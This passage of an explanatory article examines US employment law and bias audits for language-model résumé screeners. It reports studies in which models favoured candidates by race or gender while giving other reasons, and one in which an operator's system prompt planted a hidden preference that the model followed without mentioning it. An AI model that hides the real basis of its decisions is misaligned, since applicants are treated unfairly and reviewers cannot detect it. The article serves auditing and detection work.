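Now suppose the employer reads the audit and keeps using the same model and prompt. It can no longer say that it didn't know.

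Courts distinguish between knowing about an effect and intending it. In Personnel Administrator v. Feeney (1979), a constitutional case, the Supreme Court upheld a Massachusetts law that favoured veterans for state jobs, although legislators must have known that it would mostly benefit men. The Court held that intent meant acting because of the harm to women, not merely in spite of it. A federal appeals court took a similar approach to Title VII in Wood v. City of San Diego (2012), saying that awareness of a policy's adverse consequences is not enough to show disparate treatment.

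But those cases involved rules that were neutral on their face. A veterans' preference treats male and female veterans alike. The audit found that the model treats otherwise identical applicants differently when their names signal different races, so the employer knows about different treatment, not just uneven results. An employer that leaves the system running is arguably choosing to apply a standard that depends on race, which looks more like Johnson Controls than Feeney. This seems the better view, but an employer's lawyers would contest it.

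The same reasoning gives employers an incentive not to test for hidden preferences. This is risky because a plaintiff's expert may run the test during a lawsuit, and some bias-audit laws require testing.

### Can a model's score break the score-adjustment ban?

Another provision of Title VII could apply regardless of motive. Since 1991, it has been unlawful to adjust the scores of "employment related tests", use different cut-off scores or "otherwise alter the results" on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin.

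Congress had a 1980s practice in mind when it passed the 1991 ban. State employment offices gave job seekers a federal aptitude test and reported each person's percentile within their own racial group, so a Black and a White applicant with the same number of correct answers could get different reported scores. The National Academies Press' *Issues in Equity and Law* recounts that the Labor and Justice departments disagreed about whether this was legal, and the ban ended the dispute.

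An employer and an applicant could disagree about whether a language model's rating of a résumé counts as a test. The employer could say that an applicant takes a test, whereas a résumé screen only evaluates what the applicant has already done. The applicant could reply that the rating serves the same purpose as a test score, especially when there's a cut-off. The wording of Title VII gives the applicant some support, because another part of the statute refers to a "professionally developed ability test", and the broader phrase in the ban may well cover more.

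Showing that anyone adjusted the score is harder. The employment offices started with a neutral result and converted it by race. A model that favours Black names produces only one score, so there is no score without the preference to compare it with unless somebody runs the paired test. A court could decide that the ban covers only deliberate changes to an existing result. There seems to be no ruling on this point either.

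The ban is a more obvious problem for an employer that tries to correct the gap afterwards. If an audit finds that Black names raise ratings by a fifth of a point, the employer might consider subtracting that amount from every Black applicant's score or giving White applicants a lower cut-off. Either would deliberately change scores or cut-offs by race, which would be disparate treatment on its face even if the ratings aren't legally tests.

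Throwing out the results can also be unlawful. In Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), the city of New Haven discarded a promotion exam for firefighters because White candidates had done much better than Black ones. The Supreme Court ruled for the firefighters who lost promotions, because the city had no strong basis in evidence that using the results would make it liable for disparate impact. The Court left employers free to consider fairness when they design a test, before anyone takes it. Changing the prompt for all future applicants is therefore much safer than changing the scores of past ones.

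### Diversity statements as evidence

The argument so far doesn't rely on the diversity statement. An applicant's lawyers would certainly mention it, but how much it helps them depends on what it says and whether they can connect it to the decision.

Courts have given little weight to general statements about diversity. In Bernstein v. St. Paul Companies (2001), a federal court in Maryland reasoned that a commitment to diversity, if it means creating opportunities for people of different races and both sexes, doesn't prove the motive behind any particular hiring decision. The court added that few companies of any size lack such a policy. In Mlynczak v. Bodman (2006), White male employees of the Department of Energy pointed to the department's efforts to promote women and minorities. They lost because they couldn't link those efforts to the decisions they challenged.

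Employers have done worse in court when a policy included numerical targets. Xerox set racial targets for its offices and judged managers partly on meeting them. In Frank v. Xerox (2003), a federal appeals court held that a jury could treat this programme as direct evidence of discrimination. The plaintiffs were Black employees in Houston, where the company considered Black workers overrepresented.

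Duvall v. Novant Health (2024) is the best-known recent example. Novant, a hospital company, fired David Duvall, a White marketing executive with good reviews, while carrying out a plan to make its leadership more diverse. Women took over his duties. A jury found that race or sex had been a motivating factor in the firing, and the appeals court upheld that finding. The court also stressed that employers may have diversity programmes, as long as they don't base employment decisions on race or sex to carry them out.

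The court canceled the punitive damages because Duvall hadn't shown that the person who fired him knew the firing might violate federal law. An employer whose files included a paired test showing a 7-point gap would find it harder to argue that it didn't know of that risk.

The statement in the example is closer to the one in Bernstein than to Xerox's targets. But putting it in a prompt changes what lawyers can prove. The employees in Mlynczak lost because they could not link the policy to the decision. When a model screens applicants, the policy is part of the input to every decision, so the applicants' lawyers can measure how its text affects those decisions.

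A large text effect would be direct evidence that the statement affected interviews. Without one, the employer could call the statement irrelevant but would still have to answer for the gap. Even a large text effect wouldn't prove intent, because the employer's words could cause the preference without having been written for that purpose.

### Harvard, Ames and voluntary affirmative action

In Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard (2023), the Supreme Court held that the race-conscious admissions programmes at Harvard and the University of North Carolina were unlawful. It relied on the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause, which binds government bodies, and on Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which binds recipients of federal money. Hiring at an ordinary private company instead falls under Title VII, which the Court didn't interpret.

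The ruling still matters indirectly, because Justice Gorsuch pointed out in a separate opinion that the two statutes use very similar language, and critics of employers have cited the decision ever since. But private employers mostly didn't have the justification that the Court took away from universities. The EEOC notes that neither Title VII nor any Supreme Court decision has ever allowed employers to hire by race because of a general interest in diversity.

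In Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services (2025), Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, said that her employer had passed her over for a promotion and then demoted her, giving both jobs to gay colleagues. Some federal courts had required plaintiffs from majority groups to produce extra evidence, called "background circumstances", that their employer was unusual in discriminating against the majority. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement, but it did not lower the standard for proving intent. Anywhere in the country, a White applicant in the worked example now needs the same evidence as a Black applicant would if the gap were reversed.

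The employer might try to defend the gap as affirmative action. In United Steelworkers v. Weber (1979), the Supreme Court allowed an aluminium company to reserve half the places in a training programme for Black workers, who had held almost none of its skilled jobs. In Johnson v. Transportation Agency (1987), it allowed a California county agency to consider sex when promoting a woman to a type of job that no woman there had held.

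Both rulings still bind lower courts, according to the National Law Review's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026). But on June 30, 2026, the EEOC announced that it had withdrawn its guidelines on designing affirmative action plans. The guidelines required plans to be temporary, flexible and narrowly tailored, as Mondaq's *EEOC Rescinds Guidance On Permissible Affirmative Action* explains. Employers who followed the guidelines in good faith had a legal defence, which is no longer available.

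Weber and Johnson would not have helped the employer in the example much. They protect a plan that somebody adopted to correct an identified imbalance, with limits on how far it goes. A preference that no one chose has no stated purpose, limits or end date. To invoke the two cases, the employer would have to claim that it meant to prefer Black applicants, which would concede the intent the plaintiffs have to prove.

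### Federal enforcement since 2025

The EEOC takes a broad view of disparate treatment in its March 2025 guidance. It says an employer breaks the law by taking an employment action motivated even partly by race or sex, and can't justify the action by citing business necessity or its clients' wish for diversity. The agency does not call a statement valuing diversity unlawful. The guidance is not binding in itself, but it rests largely on the statute's text.

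The agency has since made such cases a priority. In its enforcement plan of June 4, 2026, it ranks disparate treatment above disparate impact and singles out companies' "aspirational goals", according to the National Law Review's *EEOC Issues New Enforcement Plan for Fiscal Years 2025-2029* (2026). An employer that adds a numerical diversity goal to its screening prompt would take a considerable risk.

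Federal agencies have mostly stopped enforcing disparate-impact liability. In April 2025, President Trump ordered them to give it low priority, and that September the EEOC told staff in an internal memo to close complaints based only on disparate impact, as reported in The Independent's *Civil rights agency drops a key tool used to investigate workplace discrimination*. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that liability based only on disparate effects would be unconstitutional.

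That opinion doesn't bind courts, and the statute hasn't changed. In October 2026, the EEOC sent the White House a rule that would withdraw the interpretive parts of its 1978 guidelines on selection procedures, the source of the four-fifths rule. The National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* notes that this wouldn't by itself remove liability under Title VII, so applicants could still sue.

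The EEOC is keen to pursue employers that favour Black or female candidates, but it has given up the theory that doesn't require proof of intent. To bring a case on the worked example, it would therefore have to argue that the model's hidden preference is intentional discrimination by the employer. If it won, Black applicants could use the same principle against a model with the opposite preference.

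### Mobley v. Workday

Many employers buy screening software from a vendor instead of writing the prompt themselves. The leading case on vendors' liability is Mobley v. Workday, in a federal court in California. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with disabilities, sued Workday in 2023 after 80 to 100 rejections from companies that used its software.

In 2024, Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday was not an employment agency but could count as an employer, as ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* reports. Title VII defines an employer to include its agents, and Mobley alleged that companies had delegated part of the job of rejecting applicants to Workday. The judge dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination, leaving only disparate impact, which shows how much harder it is to prove intent when software makes the selection.

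Lin most recently ruled on the claims on June 22, 2026. She let the plaintiffs proceed under California's employment discrimination law because Workday allegedly designs and runs its screening tools from its headquarters there, according to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. She also let a claim proceed that the software screens out people with disabilities by using stand-ins for disability. She dismissed one plaintiff's new race claim only because the plaintiff had added it without permission.

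The court hasn't decided whether the tools discriminate. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to represent nationwide classes of applicants, and Workday opposed the request on November 10. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's filings, in which Workday calls itself a software vendor that made none of the hiring decisions and says each customer chooses which features to switch on and how to configure them. Workday also says the plaintiffs report the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that used a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that didn't. A hearing is set for March 9, 2027.

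The allegations run in the opposite direction from the worked example and don't involve diversity text, but Workday's argument about configuration would matter in a case that did. Suppose a vendor supplies a model with no gap, and the gap appears only after the employer adds its careers page. The vendor and the employer could blame each other, since neither the model nor the page produces the preference alone. Paired tests could show what the model and the page each contributed, but the judge would still have to decide who was legally responsible for the combination. If Workday's customers can delegate hiring decisions to it, both Workday and the customer might be liable.

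### What developers tell their models

Developers also publish rules for how their models should respond to operators' instructions. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, operators can customise and restrict the model, but it should refuse to help with illegal action against users, including illegal discrimination based on protected characteristics. In hiring, the user is normally the recruiter and the applicant is a third party whose résumé is in the prompt, so this explicit rule doesn't clearly cover the applicant. The constitution also includes fairness among the values Claude should weigh, and Claude is supposed to consider the interests of people it isn't working for.

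OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, addresses hiring more directly. Its 2025 editions require models to comply with applicable laws and include a hiring request as an example. A user wants help choosing interview candidates for a receptionist's job and asks for someone young, female and attractive. The recommended answer declines to select by age or sex and offers to use professional criteria instead.

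A model can follow that example because the request is openly discriminatory. In the worked example, the employer's statement is lawful and the recruiter asks only whether an applicant should get an interview, so the model has nothing to refuse. To comply with a rule against discrimination, it would have to detect a preference in its own judgment of a single application, without seeing the same résumé under another name.

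## Whether the model's stated reasons reveal the preference

An employer could find a hidden preference by reading a model's reasoning if the model always mentioned an applicant's race when race affected its answer. Researchers call a chain of thought *faithful* when it includes the factors that shaped the answer. Karvonen and Marks checked this in their experiment with Meta's careers page, and none of the reasoning they examined mentioned race or gender.

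The researchers first looked at GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had written a sentence or two of reasoning before each answer. They checked the reasons from only those prompts that had produced a statistically significant preference, using a keyword search and a review by GPT-4o. Neither method found any reasons that revealed the preference. This check has weaknesses because GPT-4o was reviewing some of its own reasons, and a model that writes only two sentences may leave out everything except its main point.

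Claude 4 Sonnet gave Karvonen and Marks a better test because it wrote much longer answers. Its developer trained its reasoning with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and earlier research had suggested that such reasoning might be more faithful to how a model decides. The researchers used its answers to the prompt with 20 interview places, where it had favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 percentage points. On 63 résumés, more than half of those in the experiment, its decision reversed when the indication of the candidate's race or gender changed. Karvonen and Marks found no acknowledgement of race or gender in its reasoning for any of these résumés.

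Finding no examples in 63 résumés is fairly strong evidence that the model rarely acknowledged race or gender. If it had done so on just 5% of such résumés, there would have been only a 4% chance of finding none.

Some of the 63 reversals may have been due to chance on borderline applications, in which case the model had no racial reason to omit. But chance wouldn't produce a 10-point gap in favour of the same groups. Race or gender must have determined the outcome of some of these applications while the model gave other reasons.

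### One military career, two verdicts

Karvonen and Marks published the model's reasoning for one of the reversed decisions. The applicant has about 20 years of IT experience in the military, has supervised staff and holds a degree in electrical engineering. The model recommended an interview when the name was Tamika Williams (She/her) and advised against one when it was Todd Baker (He/him).

| Feature of the résumé | Tamika Williams, accepted | Todd Baker, rejected |
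|---|---|---|
| About 20 years in IT | Well beyond mid-level | A strength, but perhaps not enough for the top 10% |
| Military and government work | Shows discipline, and the skills carry over | May not suit a tech company |
| Résumé format | Could be more polished, but she deserves an interview anyway | Outdated, and part of the case for rejection |
| Technology used | May not match Meta's needs perfectly | No sign of modern or cloud technology |
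| Location | Not mentioned | Not stated, which could be a problem |

The model raised nearly the same doubts both times, adding only one about location for Baker, but it gave them much more weight in his case. It described the core IT skills as "transferable" with Williams, but concluded that a mostly military career and an old-fashioned résumé might keep Baker out of the top tier.

A recruiter who read only Baker's file would find the argument reasonable, since a company with 200 applicants might well prefer someone who has worked with newer systems at a similar firm. The recruiter would probably also agree with the verdict on Williams after reading only that file. A real applicant has only one file, and the contradiction appears only when somebody compares the two.

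In a loan test by Arcuschin and colleagues, a model gave opposite assessments of the same income depending on the applicant's stated ethnicity. The applicant said he was a janitor earning $156,564 a year. When the application described him as Caucasian, the model rejected him, with the explanation that the income was implausible for a janitor and possibly fraudulent. It approved the loan when he was described as African American, and its explanation described the income as strong. The model cited ethnicity as a reason in only 1.7% of the decisions that reversed in that test.

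### An automated search for unmentioned influences

Karvonen and Marks chose race and gender in advance. Arcuschin and colleagues, whose hiring results largely agreed with theirs, searched for influences without choosing traits beforehand. In their method, a language model proposes possible influences after reading only 30 of the applications and none of the screening model's answers. For hiring, it proposed 260 traits. The researchers removed three duplicates and another 167 that failed a quality check, leaving 90. The check was mainly designed to catch pairs of résumés that differed in more than the intended trait.

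Each surviving trait then goes through a paired test. For the pairs where the screening model's decisions differed, another language model reads the reasoning and judges whether the screening model cited the trait as a justification. The search reports a trait only if the screening model cited it in at most 30% of those pairs. Dismissing gender as irrelevant counts as citing it, but repeating "She/her" from the résumé doesn't.

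The search covered 630 combinations of seven models and 90 traits and reported 23 of them, or just under 4%. Eleven concerned gender, eleven race and one fluency in Spanish. GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B and Claude Sonnet 4 had six each, Grok 4.1 Fast had two, and the other three models had one each. Many of the 23 are versions of the same preference, since one test might signal gender with pronouns and another with a first name.

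The low rate doesn't mean the other traits had no influence. In a separate hiring test, good English raised the acceptance rate by 21.5 points, but the search didn't report it because the model cited it in 79% of its reasoning. Race and gender stand out among the influences that models rarely cited. The search was also more likely to find them, because the researchers told the model that proposed the traits to imagine a biased human evaluator and pay special attention to protected attributes.

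The Spanish result in QwQ-32B may also partly reflect ethnicity. A smaller follow-up with four other models found gains of 3.5 to 5 points for Spanish, while French and German made little difference. Those figures come from only 200 pairs per language and model, and none passed all the statistical checks.

The researchers tested how much the search misses by planting preferences in Gemma 3 27B through its system prompt. In 40 cases they had the model keep the preference out of its reasoning, and in another 40 they had it state the preference openly. The search found 34 of the 40 secret preferences, got the direction right for all 34, and correctly flagged none of the open ones. The experiment also shows that an operator can get a model to follow a preference without mentioning it in its reasoning.

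The six misses happened because the judging model mistook ordinary financial reasoning for a mention of the planted trait. Two of the researchers labelled 100 samples by hand, and the judging model's labels matched theirs on 84%. When the labels differed, the judge tended to find a mention where the researchers saw none, so the search probably overlooks some hidden preferences.

Karvonen and Marks found that Claude 4 Sonnet never mentioned race in its stated reasons. In the other study of the model, the search discarded one version of its preference for Black candidates because the judge decided that the model cited race too often. If the judge was right, Karvonen and Marks's finding doesn't hold for every way of signalling race.

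### Why the models leave it out

Readers of Karvonen and Marks's paper have disagreed about why models don't mention race when explaining hiring decisions. Some think models learn this in training, because developers discourage statements that sound discriminatory. A model could then stop writing about race without losing the preference. One reader raised, but doubted, the more cynical possibility that this outcome suits developers, because a small unspoken preference for Black and female candidates protects them from accusations of the opposite bias. Others replied that discrimination is illegal in both directions, so developers have customers who need neutral decisions.

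The other explanation is that the preference may be only a slight tilt in how the model weighs the facts, one that it never formulates as a reason and so isn't concealing. Karvonen and Marks point out that screening a résumé doesn't require step-by-step reasoning the way a hard problem does. A model can easily produce a plausible justification for either answer, and the justification needn't include everything that influenced the answer.

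Arcuschin and colleagues' results give some support to this second explanation. Gemma 3 27B approved loan applications 4.4 percentage points more often when they were written in formal language, but it cited the tone in only 2.4% of the decisions that reversed. Developers have no obvious reason to train a model not to mention writing style. If models leave out such a harmless influence, they may not have learned to avoid mentioning race in particular when they leave that out too.

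Still, models don't inevitably leave such traits unmentioned, since some mention them far more often than others. GPT-4.1 mentioned one race-related trait in 6% of its ordinary responses, while Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned it in 67.5%. Grok would note, for example, that an applicant named Shanice was probably from an underrepresented minority. Training may well explain a gap this large, although the experiment can't show which part of the training is responsible.

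Grok can mention demographics openly without accurately reporting how they affected its decision. In loan decisions, it noted applicants' demographics and then dismissed them as "irrelevant to financial underwriting". A reviewer would probably find that reassuring, but a model can write it and still be influenced by demographics. In hiring, the search found two preferences for Black names that Grok rarely cited.

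Karvonen and Marks's prompts may also have discouraged the models from mentioning race. Every prompt included an anti-bias instruction, and a model that has just been told to ignore race is unlikely to give race as its reason. Karvonen and Marks also looked inside some models and found hints of demographic information while the models wrote out their reasoning, but too few to support a firm conclusion.

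A researcher could narrow down how the name affects the decision by pasting the reasoning about Todd Baker under Tamika Williams's name and asking only for the final answer. If the answer remained "no", the name probably had its effect earlier, by changing which arguments the model wrote and how it weighed them. If the answer became "yes", the name would be affecting the decision directly, regardless of the reasoning.

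### Would a human reviewer notice?

Many employers rely on a person to check the model's recommendations. In one survey, 80% of organisations that use AI hiring tools said they don't reject applicants without human review, according to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025).

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested how well such a check works. They recruited 528 people in the United States through an online platform and gave them four minutes to choose three of five candidates to interview. Two candidates were White men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men. These four were equally qualified, and the fifth was clearly unqualified. The jobs ranged from nurse practitioner to housekeeper.

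Participants first chose without recommendations. They then did three more rounds with recommendations that the researchers had set but presented as coming from an AI system. One round was neutral, one moderately favoured either White or non-White candidates, and one recommended only White or only non-White candidates. A participant who avoided the unqualified candidate had to choose two people from one group and one from the other, so the researchers measured how often White candidates were in the majority.

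| Recommendations | White majority, high-paid jobs | White majority, low-paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favour White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Moderately favour non-White candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Only White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Only non-White candidates | 9% | 14% |

The participants showed no clear preference when they had no recommendations or neutral ones. When the recommendations favoured a group, the participants favoured it too, up to about 90% of the time. They followed recommendations favouring non-White candidates as readily as those favouring White candidates. In the moderate rounds, their choices were statistically indistinguishable from the recommendations. They resisted a little only when the recommendations excluded a group altogether.

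Even participants who rated the system's recommendations as poor were influenced by them. For high-paid jobs, these participants were 44.6% less likely to choose mostly White candidates when the system recommended only non-White candidates than when it recommended nobody. Wilson told the university that people accepted the system's biases "unless bias is obvious".

The preferences in real hiring models are probably much less obvious than those in this experiment, where even the moderate recommendations favoured one group about three-quarters of the time. In the test with the 63 reversals, Claude 4 Sonnet accepted 39% of applications, with a gap of 10 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. If equal numbers of equally qualified Black and White candidates had applied, about 57% of those it accepted would have been Black. A recruiter would have trouble telling that apart from ordinary variation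 in the applicant pool.

The experiment may exaggerate how easily an experienced recruiter would give in. The participants were choosing between equally good candidates, so following the recommendation cost them nothing, and most had little or no experience of hiring. A recruiter might overrule a system that passed over a visibly better applicant. On the other hand, the researchers discarded the 15% of trials in which a participant picked the unqualified candidate, so the published results come from the more attentive choices. (They also discarded 429 trials because of an error in the recommendations, leaving 1,526.)

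Training reviewers may help, but the evidence is weak. Some participants first took an implicit association test, which uses reaction times to measure how strongly people link racial groups with high or low status. They then chose candidates who went against racial stereotypes up to 13% more often. The university presents this as a possible remedy, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

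The participants saw only which candidates the system recommended, with no written reasons. Reasons might make reviewers more sceptical by giving them something to check. But a reviewer who checked the model's reasons for rejecting Todd Baker would find that his career was indeed mostly military and that he had no tech-company experience. The reviewer might then trust the rejection more.

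## What outcome audits catch and what they miss

An *outcome audit* compares interview rates across groups of real applicants, without considering the model's reasons. It needs no access to the prompt or the model, and it can catch a large disparity whatever the cause. It is much worse at finding a preference of a few percentage points, and it can't show whether a diversity statement caused one.

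### The four-fifths rule

Auditors usually calculate the *impact ratio*, one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. A ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign under the four-fifths rule. Auditors usually also test whether the difference in rates is statistically significant.

Suppose 1,000 Black and 1,000 White applicants have the same qualifications, and a model selects 44% of the Black applicants and 36% of the White applicants for interviews. Only their names cause the difference. The impact ratio is 36 / 44, or 0.82, so the employer passes the four-fifths test. But White applicants get 80 fewer interviews, a gap far too large to be chance.

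How strong a preference must be to fail the audit depends on how strict the employer is. The table uses the same bell-curve model as before, in which a name adds a fixed bonus to an applicant's score.

| Favoured group's interview rate | Lowest passing rate for the other group | Largest gap that passes | Bonus needed to reach that gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 72% | 18 points | 0.70 standard deviations |
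| 44% | 35.2% | 8.8 points | 0.23 |
| 10% | 8% | 2 points | 0.12 |
| 1% | 0.8% | 0.2 points | 0.08 |

An employer that selects most applicants can pass the rule despite a very large preference for one group. In practice, the significance check removes most of the extra sensitivity that the rule has in theory for a very selective employer. An auditor would need about 35,000 applicants in each group to reliably detect a difference between selection rates of 1% and 0.8%.

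In Karvonen and Marks's results with Meta's page, six of the seven models would have passed on their average interview rates, including Gemma-3 12B, which had a gap of 10.3 points in favour of Black names. Only Mistral would have failed. It would have passed with the anti-bias instruction that ruled out discrimination in both directions (a ratio of 0.88), but not with the one about hidden assumptions (0.71).

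The rule catches some hidden preferences. When Karvonen and Marks asked for only the top 10% of applicants, GPT-4o accepted half as many White-named applications as Black-named ones under one instruction, a ratio of 0.5 that an auditor would easily notice.

### Local Law 144 and similar duties

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best-known law based on the impact ratio. The city passed it in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to classify or recommend candidates must have had an independent auditor check the tool for bias within the past year, and must publish the impact ratios by race and sex.

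The law sets no threshold for passing an audit, and *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* points out that it doesn't require employers to act on a disparity they find. Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and only 19 audits appeared in its first six months. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) still describes the law's effect as limited for the same reason.

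Illinois and California regulate AI in hiring without requiring an audit. Since January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has barred employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating and has required them to tell applicants when they use AI. California's civil rights regulations, in force since October 2025, make an employer's testing for bias, or its failure to test, relevant evidence in a discrimination case.

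The European Union's AI Act classifies recruitment systems as high-risk. Providers will have to manage risks, govern their data and allow for human oversight, but the Act has no numerical test like the four-fifths rule. These requirements were to apply from August 2026. An amending law moved the date for uses such as recruitment to December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

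When a prompt includes diversity text, the biggest weakness in New York's approach may be its guidance on data. A vendor can give the auditor records from many employers, and the city's worked example appears to combine them, even though each employer may have added its own text to the vendor's prompt.

Suppose ten employers of equal size use the same tool. Nine of them interview 45% of both Black and White applicants. The tenth has pasted its careers page into the prompt and interviews 50% of Black applicants and 38% of White ones, a ratio of 0.76. In the pooled data, the rates are 45.5% and 44.3%, a ratio of 0.97. The tenth employer could publish the pooled ratio as evidence about its own screening.

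### Four million applications, pooled and by position

In a Stanford-led study, Bommasani and colleagues found that pooling hides disparities in real hiring data. They obtained records from pymetrics, a vendor whose tools screened about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022.

The tool used 12 or 16 short online games to measure applicants' traits, such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model (not a language model) to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. The model then recommended some applicants, and employers usually rejected the rest.

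Across all positions combined, the tool recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio was 0.90, well above the threshold. An earlier analysis by pymetrics researchers reached the same conclusion.

Bommasani and colleagues then calculated the ratios separately for each position with at least 30 applicants who had stated their race. They counted a position as having adverse impact if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was significant after a correction for testing hundreds of positions.

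| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with adverse impact against the group | 10.62% | 5.32% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.87% | 14.74% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.70% | 18.53% |
| Extra recommendations at the most-selected group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* explains how both results can be true. If a tool often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs, the two patterns cancel out in the average. (The summary says that 26% of Black applicants applied to positions with adverse impact, but in the paper that figure refers to applications.)

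Grouping similar jobs still hid adverse impact in individual positions. In computing and mathematical occupations, the combined ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, a narrow pass, but about a sixth of the individual positions had adverse impact against them. Architecture and engineering was the only occupational group that failed as a whole.

The 25.87% figure needs some care because the same disparity is more likely to be statistically significant in positions with many applicants. Popular positions are therefore more likely to count as having adverse impact, and they also account for more applications. But about 60% of applicants didn't state their race, so the researchers had to leave out many smaller positions that may also have had adverse impact.

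These results also don't show that the tool preferred anyone because of race. The games contained no names, and the study had no independent measure of who would have done the job well. The risk of pooling carries over to language models, but the direction and size of the disparities don't. Most studies of language models find preferences in the opposite direction.

Even an audit of each position covers only one decision at a time. Among pymetrics applicants, 10% of those who applied to four positions were recommended for none, as were 4% of those who applied to ten. Both rates are higher than they would be if the decisions were independent. If many employers use the same language model, an applicant whose name counts against them at one firm may face the same disadvantage at others, and no single employer's audit would reveal it.

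### Impact ratios and paired tests on the same applications

Gaebler and colleagues used both methods on the same material, which allows a direct comparison. Through a public records request, they obtained real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. For 801 applicants, they had a résumé and a recorded interview, which they transcribed. GPT-3.5 then rated each applicant from 1 to 5.

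The impact ratios depended on the rating an applicant needed to move forward. If only applicants rated 5 moved forward, the model favoured women over men, and Black and Hispanic applicants over White ones. If a 4 was enough, it favoured White applicants and treated men and women about equally. If a 3 was enough, there was little difference between any of the groups. An employer could therefore have reported a racial preference in either direction, or almost none, by choosing its cut-off.

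Most of these ratios were also very imprecise. The pool included about 360 Black and 310 White applicants. If a quarter of them received the top rating, the difference between the two groups' rates would have a margin of error of 6 to 7 percentage points.

The ratios could reflect the model's preferences, real differences between applicants, or both. For example, women in this pool may have had more teaching experience. When the researchers removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs of race and gender, the ratios changed little, so the names probably weren't the main cause.

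The paired test was clearer because differences in qualifications couldn't explain its results. The researchers made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four races and two genders, by replacing the names, pronouns and titles. This test showed the slight preference for women and non-White applicants.

The same contrast appeared in a larger set of models. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues report in *Supplemental Material for “Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities”* that almost all of 11 models could fail the four-fifths rule at some cut-off. Changing the signs of race and gender had an effect of only a few percentage points, which was largest at the highest cut-offs. Whether a model passed or failed the rule was therefore poor evidence of whether it had a preference based on names.

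Paired tests also miss some disparities. A model that is never given names could still mark applicants down for a dialect or a type of job that is more common in one group. It would pass a paired test because changing the name would make no difference, but an impact ratio might catch the disparity. An employer therefore needs the impact ratio to measure outcomes for real groups of applicants and the paired test to measure the effect of the name.

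### Whether the model can tell who is better qualified

A system that chose applicants by coin toss would pass both tests, with impact ratios close to 1 and a gap close to zero. An employer also needs to know whether the model's choices track qualifications, which is hard to check mainly because nobody has an answer key for real résumés.

Castleman and colleagues had language models write a résumé for each of 186 job descriptions that met exactly the stated requirements. They made a weaker version by removing one, two or three required qualifications, and a stronger one by adding the same number of preferred qualifications. In each pair of résumés, one candidate had all the other's qualifications and more, so a good screener should always choose that candidate.

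The best models usually chose the more qualified candidate. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 96% of pairs on average. But when the candidates differed by only one qualification, accuracy ranged from about 90% for Claude Sonnet 4 to less than 50% for Llama 3.3 70B. In most errors, the model refused to choose rather than picking the weaker candidate. Accuracy fell by about 9 points on average when the researchers used real résumés from an online forum.

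When one candidate was better qualified, the models made errors at similar rates across groups. Their preferences appeared mainly between equally qualified candidates. In those models, race and gender seem to work more like a tie-breaker than a substitute for qualifications, but many applicants near a cut-off may be close to tied.

This kind of test would improve an audit of diversity text. Deleting the text might leave the gap unchanged but make the model better or worse at recognising the stronger candidate. Nobody seems to have tested whether it does, and an employer should know before deciding what to put in its prompt.

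### An audit for diversity text

To measure the text effect properly, an auditor should run the same applications through three prompts:

1. The production prompt, exactly as the employer uses it.
2. The same prompt with the diversity text deleted.
3. The same prompt with neutral text of equal length where the diversity text was.

The third version controls for prompt length, since deleting the diversity statement also shortens the prompt. A model might become more lenient when the prompt contains less about the company, which could change the gap for reasons unrelated to diversity. The neutral text could describe the company's history, offices or expense policy. It should avoid words about teamwork, ambition or high standards, since those might also affect the results. Using several neutral passages would reduce the risk that one unusual passage skews the comparison.

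Suppose the production prompt has a 6-point gap in favour of Black names. The table shows three patterns the auditor might find (the numbers are invented).

| Prompt | The diversity wording matters | Any extra text matters | The cause is elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production prompt | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Diversity text deleted | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Neutral text instead | 1 | 6 | 6 |

Without the neutral version, an auditor couldn't tell the first two patterns apart and might blame the diversity statement for an effect that any paragraph would have had. The result of Karvonen and Marks's deletion test was closest to the last pattern. They had no neutral replacement, but the gap hardly changed when they deleted the statement, so there was little effect to explain.

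Everything else has to stay the same across the three runs, including the model version, settings, names and demand for selectivity. The auditor should also record interview rates and any scores to distinguish a stronger preference from stricter screening.

The employer then has to repeat the audit for each type of position. Castleman and colleagues found a preference for Black and female candidates in software engineering, but it was smaller or reversed for a sales job that required German. Averaging the two jobs would hide this difference, as averaging did in the pymetrics data.

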